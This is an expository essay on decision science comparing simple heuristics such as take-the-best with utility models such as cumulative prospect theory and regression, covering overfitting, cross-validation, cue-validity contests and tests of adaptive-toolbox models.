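# Simple heuristics and utility models as rival predictors of people and AI agents

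## Two ways to model a decision maker, and what it means to predict one

A model of choice uses a description of a decision, such as one between two gambles or among the cameras on a shelf, to predict what someone will pick. Economists and psychologists build such models in two main ways. A *utility model* gives each option a score and predicts that the person will take the one with the highest score. A *heuristic* is a decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. For example, a shopper might buy the cheaper camera and consider other features only if the prices are nearly equal. Psychologists who favor heuristics claim that these rules often predict new choices better than utility models do, even though utility models use more information and have more adjustable parameters. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "predict".

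### Scoring every option

The oldest utility model grew out of letters about gambling that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654. It scores a gamble by its *expected value*, the average payoff over many plays. Multiply each possible amount x by its probability p, then add up the results:

EV = Σ p · x

A 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. Someone who follows the model would turn down $49 in cash for that gamble, and most people wouldn't. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, trace the first serious trouble to the St. Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite expected value for which nobody would pay very much. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli kept the multiplying and adding but replaced the money with its *utility* u(x), which grows more slowly than the amount:

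EU = Σ p · u(x)

This is *expected utility*. Bernoulli used a logarithm for u, but a square root makes the arithmetic easier. With a square root, the gamble on $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as $25 in cash. Economists call that $25 the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, and a person whose certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value is risk averse.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms. Roughly, if a person can rank all gambles without cycles, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and the ranking of two gambles doesn't change when the same third gamble is mixed into both, then the person's choices all maximize the expected value of some function u. The last condition, *independence*, failed when the French economist Maurice Allais offered two pairs of options in 1953. The first pair was 100 million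 for sure, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was an 11% chance of 100 million, or a 10% chance of 500 million. Most people take the sure thing in the first pair and the 500 million gamble in the second. With u(0) set to 0, the first choice implies u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), which simplifies to 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500). The second choice implies the reverse, so no function u fits both.

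The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky responded with prospect theory in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, then revised it into *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT), the utility model that heuristics most often have to beat. CPT keeps the multiplying and adding and bends both ingredients. Its value function works on gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now:

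v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar count for less. The factor 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice an equal gain. A second curve turns probabilities into weights:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

This curve raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13.

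For a 50% chance of $100, the value of the prize is 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5. The weight uses 0.5^0.61 ≈ 0.655, which gives w(0.5) ≈ 0.655 / 1.31^1.64 ≈ 0.421. The score is 0.421 × 57.5 ≈ 24.2, and the sure amount with that score is 24.2^(1/0.88), or about $37. The median participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment considered the gamble worth $36.

Cumulative weighting matters when a gamble has several prizes. The original theory transformed each probability separately, so it could recommend a gamble that was plainly worse than the alternative. In CPT, the weight of a prize is w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better). For an even chance of $50 or $100, the $100 keeps its weight of 0.421, and the $50 gets w(1) − w(0.5) = 0.579. The formulas then give a certainty equivalent of about $70.50, compared with a median answer of $71.

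The formulas fit other gambles less closely. For a 5% chance of $100, they give about $10, which is correctly above the expected value of $5 but below the median answer of $14. For a coin flip that might lose $100, the formulas put the minimum acceptable gain at about $274, but the median participant wanted only $202.

The parameter values are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and lists of sure amounts. Twenty-two of the 25 showed the pattern that the curves describe, taking risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoiding risk when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman trusted this qualitative pattern more than the numbers, because a test of the theory gets mixed up with a test of the particular formula chosen for a curve. Loss aversion now looks somewhat weaker than their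 median of 2.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites a 2024 meta-analysis with a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69.

### Does anyone actually calculate like this?

A utility model is usually defended as an *as-if model*, which predicts what people choose without claiming to describe how they choose. Such a model may raise probabilities to the power 0.61, though presumably nobody does this before buying a lottery ticket. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in 1953. A physicist could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player solves equations of motion. The player doesn't solve them, but he would not be an expert if his shots strayed far from the solutions. On this view, false assumptions about mental arithmetic do no harm as long as the predictions are right.

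Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, thought economists had given up too early on modeling the decision process. His term *bounded rationality* describes behavior that fits the information and computing power people actually have. One of his examples was chess, which people play even though the calculation game theory prescribes would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was *satisficing*, in which a person sets a level that counts as good enough, looks at the options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. Many economists adopted the idea in a form Simon did not intend. They added the time and effort of thinking to the maximization problem and assumed people act as if they had calculated the solution to the enlarged problem.

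Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-if behavioral economics*, later made the same complaint about prospect theory. They object that behavioral economists add parameters to fit people's choices when they should be specifying the psychological process that produces them. A fielder running to catch a fly ball illustrates why the process can matter. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player behaves as if he had solved differential equations for the ball's path. Experiments point to a much simpler method, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, call the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the player fixes his eyes on it and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Both accounts predict that he will end up in the right place. But a player who uses the heuristic never computes where the ball will land, so there is no reason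 to expect that he could point to the spot halfway through the run.

### Rules that leave things out

Gigerenzer and his colleagues define a heuristic by three rules. A *search rule* sets which pieces of information, or *cues*, the person looks at and in what order. A *stopping rule* sets when the search ends, and a *decision rule* turns what the person has found into a choice. Satisficing also fits this scheme, except that the person searches through options instead of cues.

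Suppose someone must choose between two apartments. The first is cheaper; the second is larger and closer to work. A *lexicographic* rule compares them on one attribute at a time, in a fixed order, and stops at the first one on which the apartments differ. If rent comes first, the person takes the cheaper apartment without considering size or location. *Tallying* counts the attributes that favor each apartment, weighting them equally, so the larger and closer apartment wins by two to one. A utility model weights the three attributes and adds them up, so the result depends on the weights.

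Tallying and weighted adding are *compensatory* because enough strengths elsewhere can make up for a weakness on one attribute. The lexicographic rule is *noncompensatory* because no amount of space or convenience can make up for losing on rent. But the two kinds of model can still make the same choices. If the three yes-or-no attributes have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weighted sum picks the same apartment as the lexicographic rule every time, because 4 exceeds 2 + 1. Choices alone can't separate the two models then. A heuristic that predicts choices well may therefore also be only an as-if model, and finding out whether people actually use it means checking what information they look at or how long they take.

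In the research that Kahneman and Tversky began in the 1970s, heuristics served mostly to explain errors. Researchers who defended heuristics generally argued that they save effort at the expense of some accuracy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his group make a stronger claim, that leaving information out can make judgments *more* accurate even when using it would take no effort. Their term *ecological rationality* means that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. For example, choosing an apartment by rent alone is sensible only in a city where apartments differ in little else. On this view, people have a set of such rules, an "adaptive toolbox", and pick one to suit the task.

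### Fitting and predicting

The claim that less information can give more accuracy rests on a statistical fact about models in general. Suppose a woman would sell a chance to win $100 for an average of 80 cents per percentage point of winning chance, but her answers vary by a few dollars from day to day. An experimenter asks for her price at chances of 10, 20 and 30 percent, then fits two models to her answers. One is a straight line through zero, with one adjustable parameter, and the other is a quadratic curve, with three. The experimenter then asks for her price at a 40 percent chance.

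| Chance of $100 | Her answer | Straight line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $8.14 | $10 |
| 20% | $13 | $16.29 | $13 |
| 30% | $26 | $24.43 | $26 |
| 40% (new) | $31 | $32.57 | $49 |

The curve fits the first three answers perfectly but misses the fourth by $18. The line misses each of the first three by a dollar or more and the fourth by $1.57. With three parameters and three data points, the curve has *overfitted*, reproducing the woman's mood swings along with her habit, and the swings don't repeat. To guard against this, researchers judge a model by *out-of-sample prediction*, testing it on data not used to set its parameters. In *cross-validation*, they split one data set, fit the model to one part and test it on the other.

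Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate the same thing with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days. Every extra degree of flexibility brought the curve closer to the sample, but the error on new days fell only up to degree 4 and then rose. They explain the result with a standard decomposition:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer, over many possible samples, is from the truth. *Variance* is how much its answers vary from one sample to the next. A rigid model has more bias and less variance than a flexible one, so it can predict better when data are scarce. More data reduce the variance, which shrinks the flexible model's disadvantage. Any report that a simple rule beat a complex one should therefore give the sample size.

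This also changes how to read CPT's successes above. The $37 against $36 is a fit, because answers like that one were used to set the parameters. Applying the 1992 values to another laboratory's gambles would be a prediction, and a harder test than refitting them to half of the new data. Heuristics with few or no parameters have the same problem, because somebody chose the rule, often after seeing a good deal of earlier data. For the priority heuristic, a lexicographic rule for gambles, Brandstätter and colleagues used earlier experiments to decide which attribute comes first and how large a difference ends the search. That is legitimate, but only tests on new gambles can show whether they chose correctly.

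### Predicting the world and predicting the chooser

Saying that a heuristic "predicts better" can mean that it better predicts the world or that it better predicts a decision maker. For example, take-the-best is a lexicographic rule that can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It checks cues, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, in order of how often each points to the right answer. A researcher can compare the rule's answers with the census to test whether it predicts which city is larger, or with a particular person's answers to test whether it predicts that person's choices.

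A rule's accuracy in answering questions is weak evidence that it predicts people's answers. Suppose the rule and a person each get 75 of 100 city pairs right. They could agree on all 100 if they miss the same 25, or on only 50 if they never miss the same pair. In the second case, a coin flip would predict the person's answers just as well as the rule. A utility or regression model that is less accurate than the rule on census data could still be better at predicting what people say.

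We can infer how people choose from which rules predict the world well only if we also assume that people have come to use the rules that work. Evolution or learning might have brought this about, and the adaptive toolbox is a hypothesis of this kind, but it needs its own evidence from people's behavior. The first sense of prediction, predicting the world, mostly doesn't apply to gambles and shopping. No outside record shows which camera a person ought to prefer, so a model of such choices can only be right or wrong about the chooser. Which rule would earn more money is a separate question that one can still ask.

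### When the outcome depends on someone else

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what the others do, so a player has to guess what they will do before scoring each option. Game theorists usually supply that guess by assuming an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium model predicts that people will play such a set. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

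The prediction doesn't change if the same two people play ten rounds. Both should defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first, so they end with $10 each. Two players who use tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, end with $30 each. Gigerenzer and Brighton count this among their cases of less being more. The result is about earnings, though, and whether people actually play tit-for-tat is again a separate question.

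An equilibrium model also assumes more than a utility model does. It assumes both that players maximize utility and that their beliefs about each other are correct, so when its prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong. *Level-k* models drop the second assumption. A level-0 player follows some naive strategy, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a variant of satisficing, although every player above level 0 still maximizes, based on a belief about the opponent that may be wrong.

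## Take-the-best against multiple regression in twenty data sets

The best-known evidence that ignoring information can improve predictions about the world began with a study of German cities. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) listed nine yes-or-no cues for each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They compared several ways of using those cues to work out which of two cities is larger. Their own candidate was take-the-best, and its main rival was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a number from a weighted sum of cues. Regression sets the weights so that the sum fits the known cases as closely as possible, and it allows for overlap between the cues.

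### Hamburg or Cologne

A person who uses take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. *Recognition.* If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you know both, go on.
2. *Search.* Look up both cities on the most valid cue you haven't tried yet.
3. *Stop.* If one city has the feature and the other doesn't (or you don't know whether it does), stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.
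4. *Decide.* Choose the city with the feature. If you run out of cues, guess.

The *validity* of a cue is how often it is right when it points to one of the cities:

v = correct / (correct + wrong)

A cue's validity is calculated only from pairs in which one city has the feature and the other doesn't. In 87% of the pairs where only one city has a team in the top soccer league, that city is the larger one, so the soccer cue has a validity of 0.87. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, because Berlin is the largest city, but this cue is nearly useless since it separates only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs.

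| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| Intercity train stop | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter license plate code | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

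The first four cues favor neither Hamburg nor Cologne. The fifth favors Hamburg and ends the search, and Hamburg is in fact larger, with 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 0.95 million. The license plate cue favors Cologne, but a person using take-the-best never gets to it. A person using tallying counts five features for each city and has to guess. Weighted tallying, which adds up the cues' validities, gives Hamburg 4.04 and Cologne 4.02.

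Take-the-best also makes mistakes that no later cue can correct. Essen and Dortmund have the same values on the first two cues, and only Dortmund has a soccer team, so the rule picks Dortmund as the larger city, although Essen had about 28,000 more people.

### The first contest

Real people know only some of these facts, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge. The simulated people recognized anywhere from none to all 83 of the cities, and knew anywhere from none to all of the facts about the ones they recognized. To make recognition realistic, Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked 26 Chicago undergraduates which cities they had heard of. A city the students recognized was larger than one they didn't about 80% of the time. Someone who recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them can therefore use recognition on about half the pairs, getting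 80% of those right and 50% of the rest by guessing, or 65% overall.

Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best and weighted tallying both got 65.8% of the pairs right, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20. Two other linear rules got about 62%. They counted missing features against a city, so they sometimes picked a city the simulated person had never heard of over a familiar one with few features. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules choose the recognized city first, the gap disappeared, so part of the apparent advantage of deciding on one cue came from recognition.

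The researchers also tested regression only on the 83 cities whose actual populations they had used to compute its weights. If anything, this helped regression, since overfitting doesn't lower accuracy when the test repeats the training data. But it means the result was a tie in fitting known cities, while the interesting claim about heuristics concerns predicting new cases.

### Nineteen more data sets, and a proper split

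Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that test in 1999. They added 19 data sets to the German cities, and in each one they set the rules up on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Ten of the twenty came from a textbook on applied regression. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which house costs more, which professor earns more and which of two mammals sleeps longer. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* also mentions the fertility of fish. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

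| Rule | Cues looked up | Correct on the fitted data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One-cue rule, random cue order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the best of the four methods at fitting known data but only third at predicting new data. It lost nine points between the two tests, while each of the others lost four. The result surprised people in the field. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when the researchers asked audiences in advance how take-the-best would do, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that it would predict 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

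Still, three points is a modest lead. The chance error in each score is under half a point, so the lead isn't due to how the researchers happened to split the data. It is less clear whether these twenty data sets are a fair sample of the problems people face. Much of take-the-best's score depends on its cue order, since a random order lowers it by six points (last row of the table). The figure of 2.4 cues counts only the cues used when making a decision, but finding the order beforehand means working out the validities by comparing the known cases on every cue.

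### Was regression a weak opponent?

*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) retested take-the-best on the German cities against four other methods: a three-layer neural network, two models that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. All four can learn patterns that a weighted sum can't express. When the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, or about 33, take-the-best did as well as any of them or better. With larger samples, the other methods were more accurate. Chater and colleagues concluded that take-the-best performs impressively but not noticeably better than the alternatives, so its accuracy is no strong reason to prefer it as a model of the mind.

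Henry Brighton replied in 2006 with a reanalysis of the contest. Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on. This rewards overfitting, especially when the training sample is large. After training on 80 of the 83 cities, a method is tested mostly on questions whose answers were in its training data. When Brighton tested the methods only on cities they had not trained on, take-the-best outperformed the other methods at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this was "the rule rather than the exception" in the other data sets.

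Brighton's objection to the original test seems methodologically right to me, and it removes the evidence that take-the-best falls behind on large samples of cities.

The network in the comparison that Gigerenzer and Brighton plot is only a linear perceptron, which is essentially logistic regression, and not the three-layer network that Chater and colleagues used. Some sophisticated Bayesian methods also did slightly better than the one-cue rules, which Todd and Gigerenzer describe as doing "nearly as well."

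### Why ignoring cues helped

A decision tree can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can give, so with unlimited data it should do at least as well. Take-the-best can therefore predict more accurately than the tree only by having less variance.

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute the lower variance to the way take-the-best orders its cues. It scores each cue separately, ignoring the others. Because cues overlap, the soccer cue's overall validity of 0.87 may be a poor guide to how well it predicts in the pairs of cities that the exposition cue failed to separate. A "greedy" version of take-the-best addresses this problem by recomputing each cue's validity on the pairs that earlier cues left undecided.

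The correction quickly reduces the data available for scoring each cue. Suppose the training sample has ten cities, which make 45 pairs. Four cities have feature A and four have feature B, including two that have both. Scored separately, B separates 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. If A comes first, it settles 24 pairs and leaves 21, and B separates only 12 of those. The greedy version therefore scores B on half as many pairs, and later cues on even fewer, so its cue order changes more from one sample to the next.

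Other researchers have proved that the greedy version fits known data better, but on new German cities its accuracy drops to about the level of the machine-learning methods. Regression has a similar difficulty because it also estimates how the cues overlap. Regularized regression pulls the estimated weights toward simple values, which adds some bias to reduce variance, much as take-the-best does.

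The other half of Chater and colleagues' argument concerns the classical norms of rationality. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had presented take-the-best as proof that good inference doesn't need to satisfy them. Chater and colleagues reply that these norms, like the billiard player's equations, were never meant to describe calculations in anyone's head. A person could use take-the-best without knowing any probability theory, but we would still need probability theory to explain why the rule succeeds. The bias-variance account, which is ordinary statistics, supports them on this point, though the rule remains just as simple to use.

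### When one cue is enough

Low variance would not help if ignoring most of the cues introduced a large bias. Ignoring them introduces no bias under three conditions, in the sense that a one-cue rule gives the same answer as a linear rule with the same cue order.

The simplest is *dominance*. If one city is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one, every sensible rule picks it, however the rule weights the cues.

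*Cumulative dominance* requires knowing the order of the weights but not their sizes. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates it with two piles of coins. One has 6 dollar coins, 4 half-dollars and 2 dimes; the other has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more half-dollars, so there is no simple dominance. The running totals, starting from the most valuable coin, are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. Because the first pile's total is higher at every step, it must be worth more as long as dollars are worth more than half-dollars and half-dollars more than dimes. Cumulative dominance also holds between Hamburg and Cologne. Hamburg's running total is higher at the fifth cue, and Cologne's only equals it at the sixth. Any linear rule whose weights decrease in the order of the table will pick Hamburg, although tallying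 finds a tie.

The last condition concerns the weights themselves. They are *noncompensatory* if each one is larger than all the later ones put together, like the 4, 2 and 1 in the apartment example:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₖ, w₂ > w₃ + … + wₖ, and so on

With yes-or-no cues, the linear rule and the lexicographic rule then always agree.

Even when take-the-best agrees with a linear rule, it may predict poorly from a small sample, because it still has to estimate the cue order from the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias. It predicted worse than its greedy version there because its variance was higher. In another artificial environment, where the cues overlapped heavily, take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version. Ignoring overlap between cues can therefore make predictions worse, even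 in an environment that seems well suited to take-the-best.

### How often real data are like this

Earlier researchers had found noncompensatory weights in at least three of the original twenty data sets. Şimşek looked for all three conditions in 51 data sets, which included those twenty and covered subjects from ecology to sports. For each data set, Şimşek fitted a regularized linear rule and checked how it decided pairs outside its training data. The averages below come from two versions of the data, one with the original numbers and one with each number replaced by "high" or "low". The two dominance rows include pairs in which the objects are equivalent.

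| Share of pairs | Yes-or-no attributes | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 51% | 25% |
| Cumulative dominance | 87% | 58% |
| First attribute that differs gives the linear rule's answer | 93% | 83% |

On average, only 17% of the fitted rules had strictly noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. The 93% in the table is so high because overturning the first attribute usually takes several later ones that all point the other way. For example, weights of 4, 3 and 2 on three yes-or-no attributes are compensatory, since 3 + 2 is more than 4. But if the attributes are independent and each is as likely to be present as absent, both later ones go against the first in only one of every 16 pairs that differ on the first.

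The lexicographic rule was nearly as accurate as the full linear rule. On average, it reached 97.6% of the linear rule's accuracy with yes-or-no attributes and 93.5% with the original numbers, though only 51% in the worst data set with the original numbers. Reducing numbers to "high" and "low" made the linear rule itself less accurate. It got 79% of pairs right with the original numbers and 74% with the reduced ones, a bigger difference than the three points between take-the-best and regression in the 1999 contest.

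Şimşek's lexicographic rule also had an advantage over take-the-best, because its cue order came from the fitted linear rule. Şimşek says that the study tested no particular heuristic. It shows that a one-cue rule with a good cue order would lose little accuracy in most of these environments. The contests with new data test whether take-the-best finds a good enough order from a small sample, and it has performed well in them.

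### Accuracy is not yet psychology

All of these contests tested how well the rules predict the world. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed in their simulation that people use take-the-best, and experiments are needed to test whether they do. Judging by Şimşek's figures, such experiments need careful design. If a one-cue rule and a linear rule agree on 93% of pairs, only about seven of 100 randomly chosen pairs in a quiz would help show which rule a person was using.

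## How people select among simple rules, and whether that theory can be tested

Experimenters often use a stock market game to get pairs on which take-the-best disagrees with its rivals. Participants repeatedly pick the more profitable of two made-up companies, using a few yes-or-no cues such as whether turnover grew in recent months. The cues are hidden at first, and participants usually pay a small fee to uncover each one. The main rival to take-the-best in these experiments is *weighted addition*, the same sum of validities that Gigerenzer and Goldstein called weighted tallying.

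### Which rule does this person use?

Researchers usually classify people by assuming that each person follows one rule throughout and slips at a constant rate. Suppose a woman judges 20 pairs, and 17 of her answers match take-the-best while 11 match weighted addition. If she was using take-the-best, she slipped 3 times in 20, and the probability of her answers at that rate is 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³, or about 0.0002. If she was using weighted addition, she slipped 9 times in 20, and the probability is 0.55¹¹ × 0.45⁹, or about 0.000001. Her answers are about 200 times as probable under take-the-best, so researchers classify her as a take-the-best user. This method always picks a rule from the list being compared, so it can mislabel someone who uses a rule that isn't on it.

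When Bröder (2000) raised the price of cues in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, one of the first such studies, about 65% of participants chose in line with take-the-best. Other studies had found far fewer users, and a follow-up experiment traced the difference to the price. But Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, point out two weaknesses in the result. Participants could buy cues only in order of validity, the order take-the-best uses. They may also have stopped early because they disliked paying, without considering whether another cue was worth the money.

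Bröder and his colleagues dealt with the second problem by keeping the price of cues constant and changing the payoffs. In some versions of the game, extra cues led to enough correct answers to cover their price, and in others they didn't. Across 11 groups of people new to the task, the share who used take-the-best rose with the rule's expected payoff relative to weighted addition (r = 0.83). Most people used the better-paying rule, but a substantial minority in every group did not.

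Take-the-best is worse at describing when people stop looking for cues. Newell and Shanks found in 2003 that people used it more when cues were expensive and when they knew the cues' validities, but many kept buying cues after finding one that separated the companies. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) reanalyzed an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which each cue cost 1 penny and a correct answer earned 7. A participant who bought all six cues could make at most a penny, while guessing without buying any earned 3.5 pence on average. Even in the last third of 180 trials, only 11 of 24 participants appeared to use take-the-best, while nine seemed to weigh several cues. In a second experiment, 38% of participants kept buying a useless cue.

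### Picking the rule is the hard part

Bröder and his colleague Stefanie Schiffer tested whether people fall back on one-cue rules when adding up cues is too much work. They made some participants count the nines in a stream of digits while playing a game in which the one-cue rule take-the-best paid slightly more. Of the undistracted participants, 60% used take-the-best. Only 26% of the distracted ones did, and the rest mostly used compensatory rules. In other games where take-the-best paid better, its users also scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. Bröder and Newell conclude that adding up a few cues on a screen takes little effort, and that working out which rule earns more is the hard part.

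The pattern reverses when people have to remember the cues. In another experiment, participants memorized facts about suspects in a fictional crime and then judged which of two was more likely to be guilty. A distracting task made them use take-the-best more. Reanalyses of such experiments found that take-the-best users took longer on pairs for which the rule has to retrieve more cues, which suggests that they stopped at the first cue that favored one option. These findings are among the better evidence that the rule describes how people decide and is more than an as-if model, but they come from tasks with at most three options and six cues.

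People also get stuck in habits. When Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs after 80 trials, most participants kept the rule they had been using, and a hint about the change barely helped.

### A model of learning from payoffs

A theory in which people have a set of rules needs to explain how they select one. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which rule to use from payoffs. Their participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six yes-or-no cues, and were told how important each cue was. Each person judged 168 pairs and got feedback after every choice. The experimenters arranged the feedback to reward take-the-best for one group of 20 and weighted addition for another group of 20.

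In their model, a person has an *expectancy* q for each rule, which starts at

q₁(i) = r · w · βᵢ

Here r is the payoff for a correct answer and βᵢ is the person's initial preference for rule i. The preferences sum to 1. The number w sets how much experience it takes to change them. On each trial, the person selects a rule with a probability equal to its share of the total expectancy:

pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

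The payoff then goes to the rule that matches the person's choice:

qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + Iₜ(i) · payoffₜ

I is 1 if the rule matches the choice and 0 if it doesn't. If both rules match, they divide the payoff in proportion to their selection probabilities. Finally, the person slips with probability ε and gives the answer that the selected rule rejects. With two rules that disagree, the chance of the answer that take-the-best favors is therefore

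p(answer) = p(take-the-best) · (1 − ε) + p(weighted addition) · ε

Rieskamp fitted this model to the experiment with the 1-penny cues. On average, w was 18, the initial preference was 0.41 for take-the-best and 0.59 for weighted addition, and ε was 0.18. The table uses these values with r = 7 and leaves out the price of cues. It is for a person who keeps succeeding with take-the-best on pairs where the rules disagree.

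| Successes so far | Expectancy of take-the-best | Expectancy of weighted addition | Chance of selecting take-the-best | Chance of giving its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7 | 74.3 | 41% | 44% |
| 1 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 79.7 | 74.3 | 52% | 51% |
| 10 | 121.7 | 74.3 | 62% | 58% |
| 30 | 261.7 | 74.3 | 78% | 68% |

When the rules agree on a pair, the preference between them doesn't change, because both expectancies grow by the same percentage. The model also accounts for habits. At the start, take-the-best needs four successes to overtake weighted addition, but it needs 64 if weighted addition has already earned 60 rewards on its own.

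According to the fitted model, 14 of the 24 participants in the penny experiment began with a preference for weighted addition, and the group moved toward take-the-best with experience. People who had worked out the costs beforehand would have begun with a frugal rule. The model assigned an average probability of 0.71 to the choices people made, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip. That is a modest success, since Rieskamp fitted three parameters for each person to those same choices.

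### Could any choices count against a toolbox?

Critics of the adaptive toolbox say that it can explain anything. Suppose a researcher lists some rules but doesn't specify when people use each one. A choice then contradicts the theory only if no rule on the list would produce it. Take-the-best picks Hamburg over Cologne, and a rule that starts with license plates picks Cologne, so a toolbox containing both is compatible with either answer. If people make a choice that none of the rules would produce, the researcher can add another rule. At the extreme, the toolbox has a separate rule for every person and every problem, so the theory fits any possible data and makes no predictions.

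Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) call this "strategy sprawl" in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*. It is the overfitting problem again, because a large enough collection of rules is as flexible as any regression, even if each rule is very simple. This is awkward for people who criticize regression for its flexibility. The same problem arises with the priority heuristic, whose defenders attribute some of its failures to people switching to another heuristic.

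One way to make the theory testable is to specify the selection process in advance. Rieskamp and Otto's model has only two rules, and it would count against the model if people rewarded for using take-the-best shifted toward weighted addition, or if they switched rules immediately when the payoffs changed. Other theories derive the selection from how much computation each rule requires.

The other reply is to charge a model for every tool it adds. Scheibehenne and his coauthors do this with the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. To get the probability of data D under a model, they average over all the parameter values θ that the model allows:

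p(D | model) = ∫ p(D | θ) · p(θ) dθ

The average penalizes flexibility. Suppose a man judges ten pairs on which take-the-best and weighted addition disagree, and ignore slips for now. A model with only take-the-best predicts with probability 1 that all ten answers will follow take-the-best. A toolbox with both rules also has a mixing proportion, the share of judgments on which he uses take-the-best. If every proportion is equally likely beforehand, every count of take-the-best answers from zero to ten has probability 1/11. So if all ten answers follow take-the-best, the Bayes factor is 11 in favor of the single rule. One answer that followed weighted addition would rule out the single-rule model but not the toolbox.

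If the models allow for mistakes in applying a rule, the evidence shifts more gradually between a single rule and a toolbox of several. Scheibehenne and colleagues tested this in simulations with 80 choices. When the simulated person always used one rule without error, the Bayes factor was 40 in favor of the single rule. When the person used a second rule for 16 of the choices, it was 19 in favor of the toolbox.

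They then applied the method to each participant's last 48 choices in the creditworthiness experiment. Among the 20 people whom feedback had rewarded for weighted addition, that rule alone fit 14 better than the two-rule toolbox did. Among the 20 rewarded for take-the-best, the toolbox fit 16 better than take-the-best alone did. The estimated share of take-the-best was 71% in the take-the-best group and 10% in the weighted-addition group. So people responded strongly to the feedback, but many of those trained on take-the-best still weighed cues some of the time.

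Adding tallying as a third tool mostly made the toolbox worse. The two-rule version also described at least 35 of the 40 people better than an *exemplar model*, which assumes people judge a new pair by its similarity to remembered cases. Scheibehenne and colleagues note that this isn't surprising, because the experiment had taught people those two rules.

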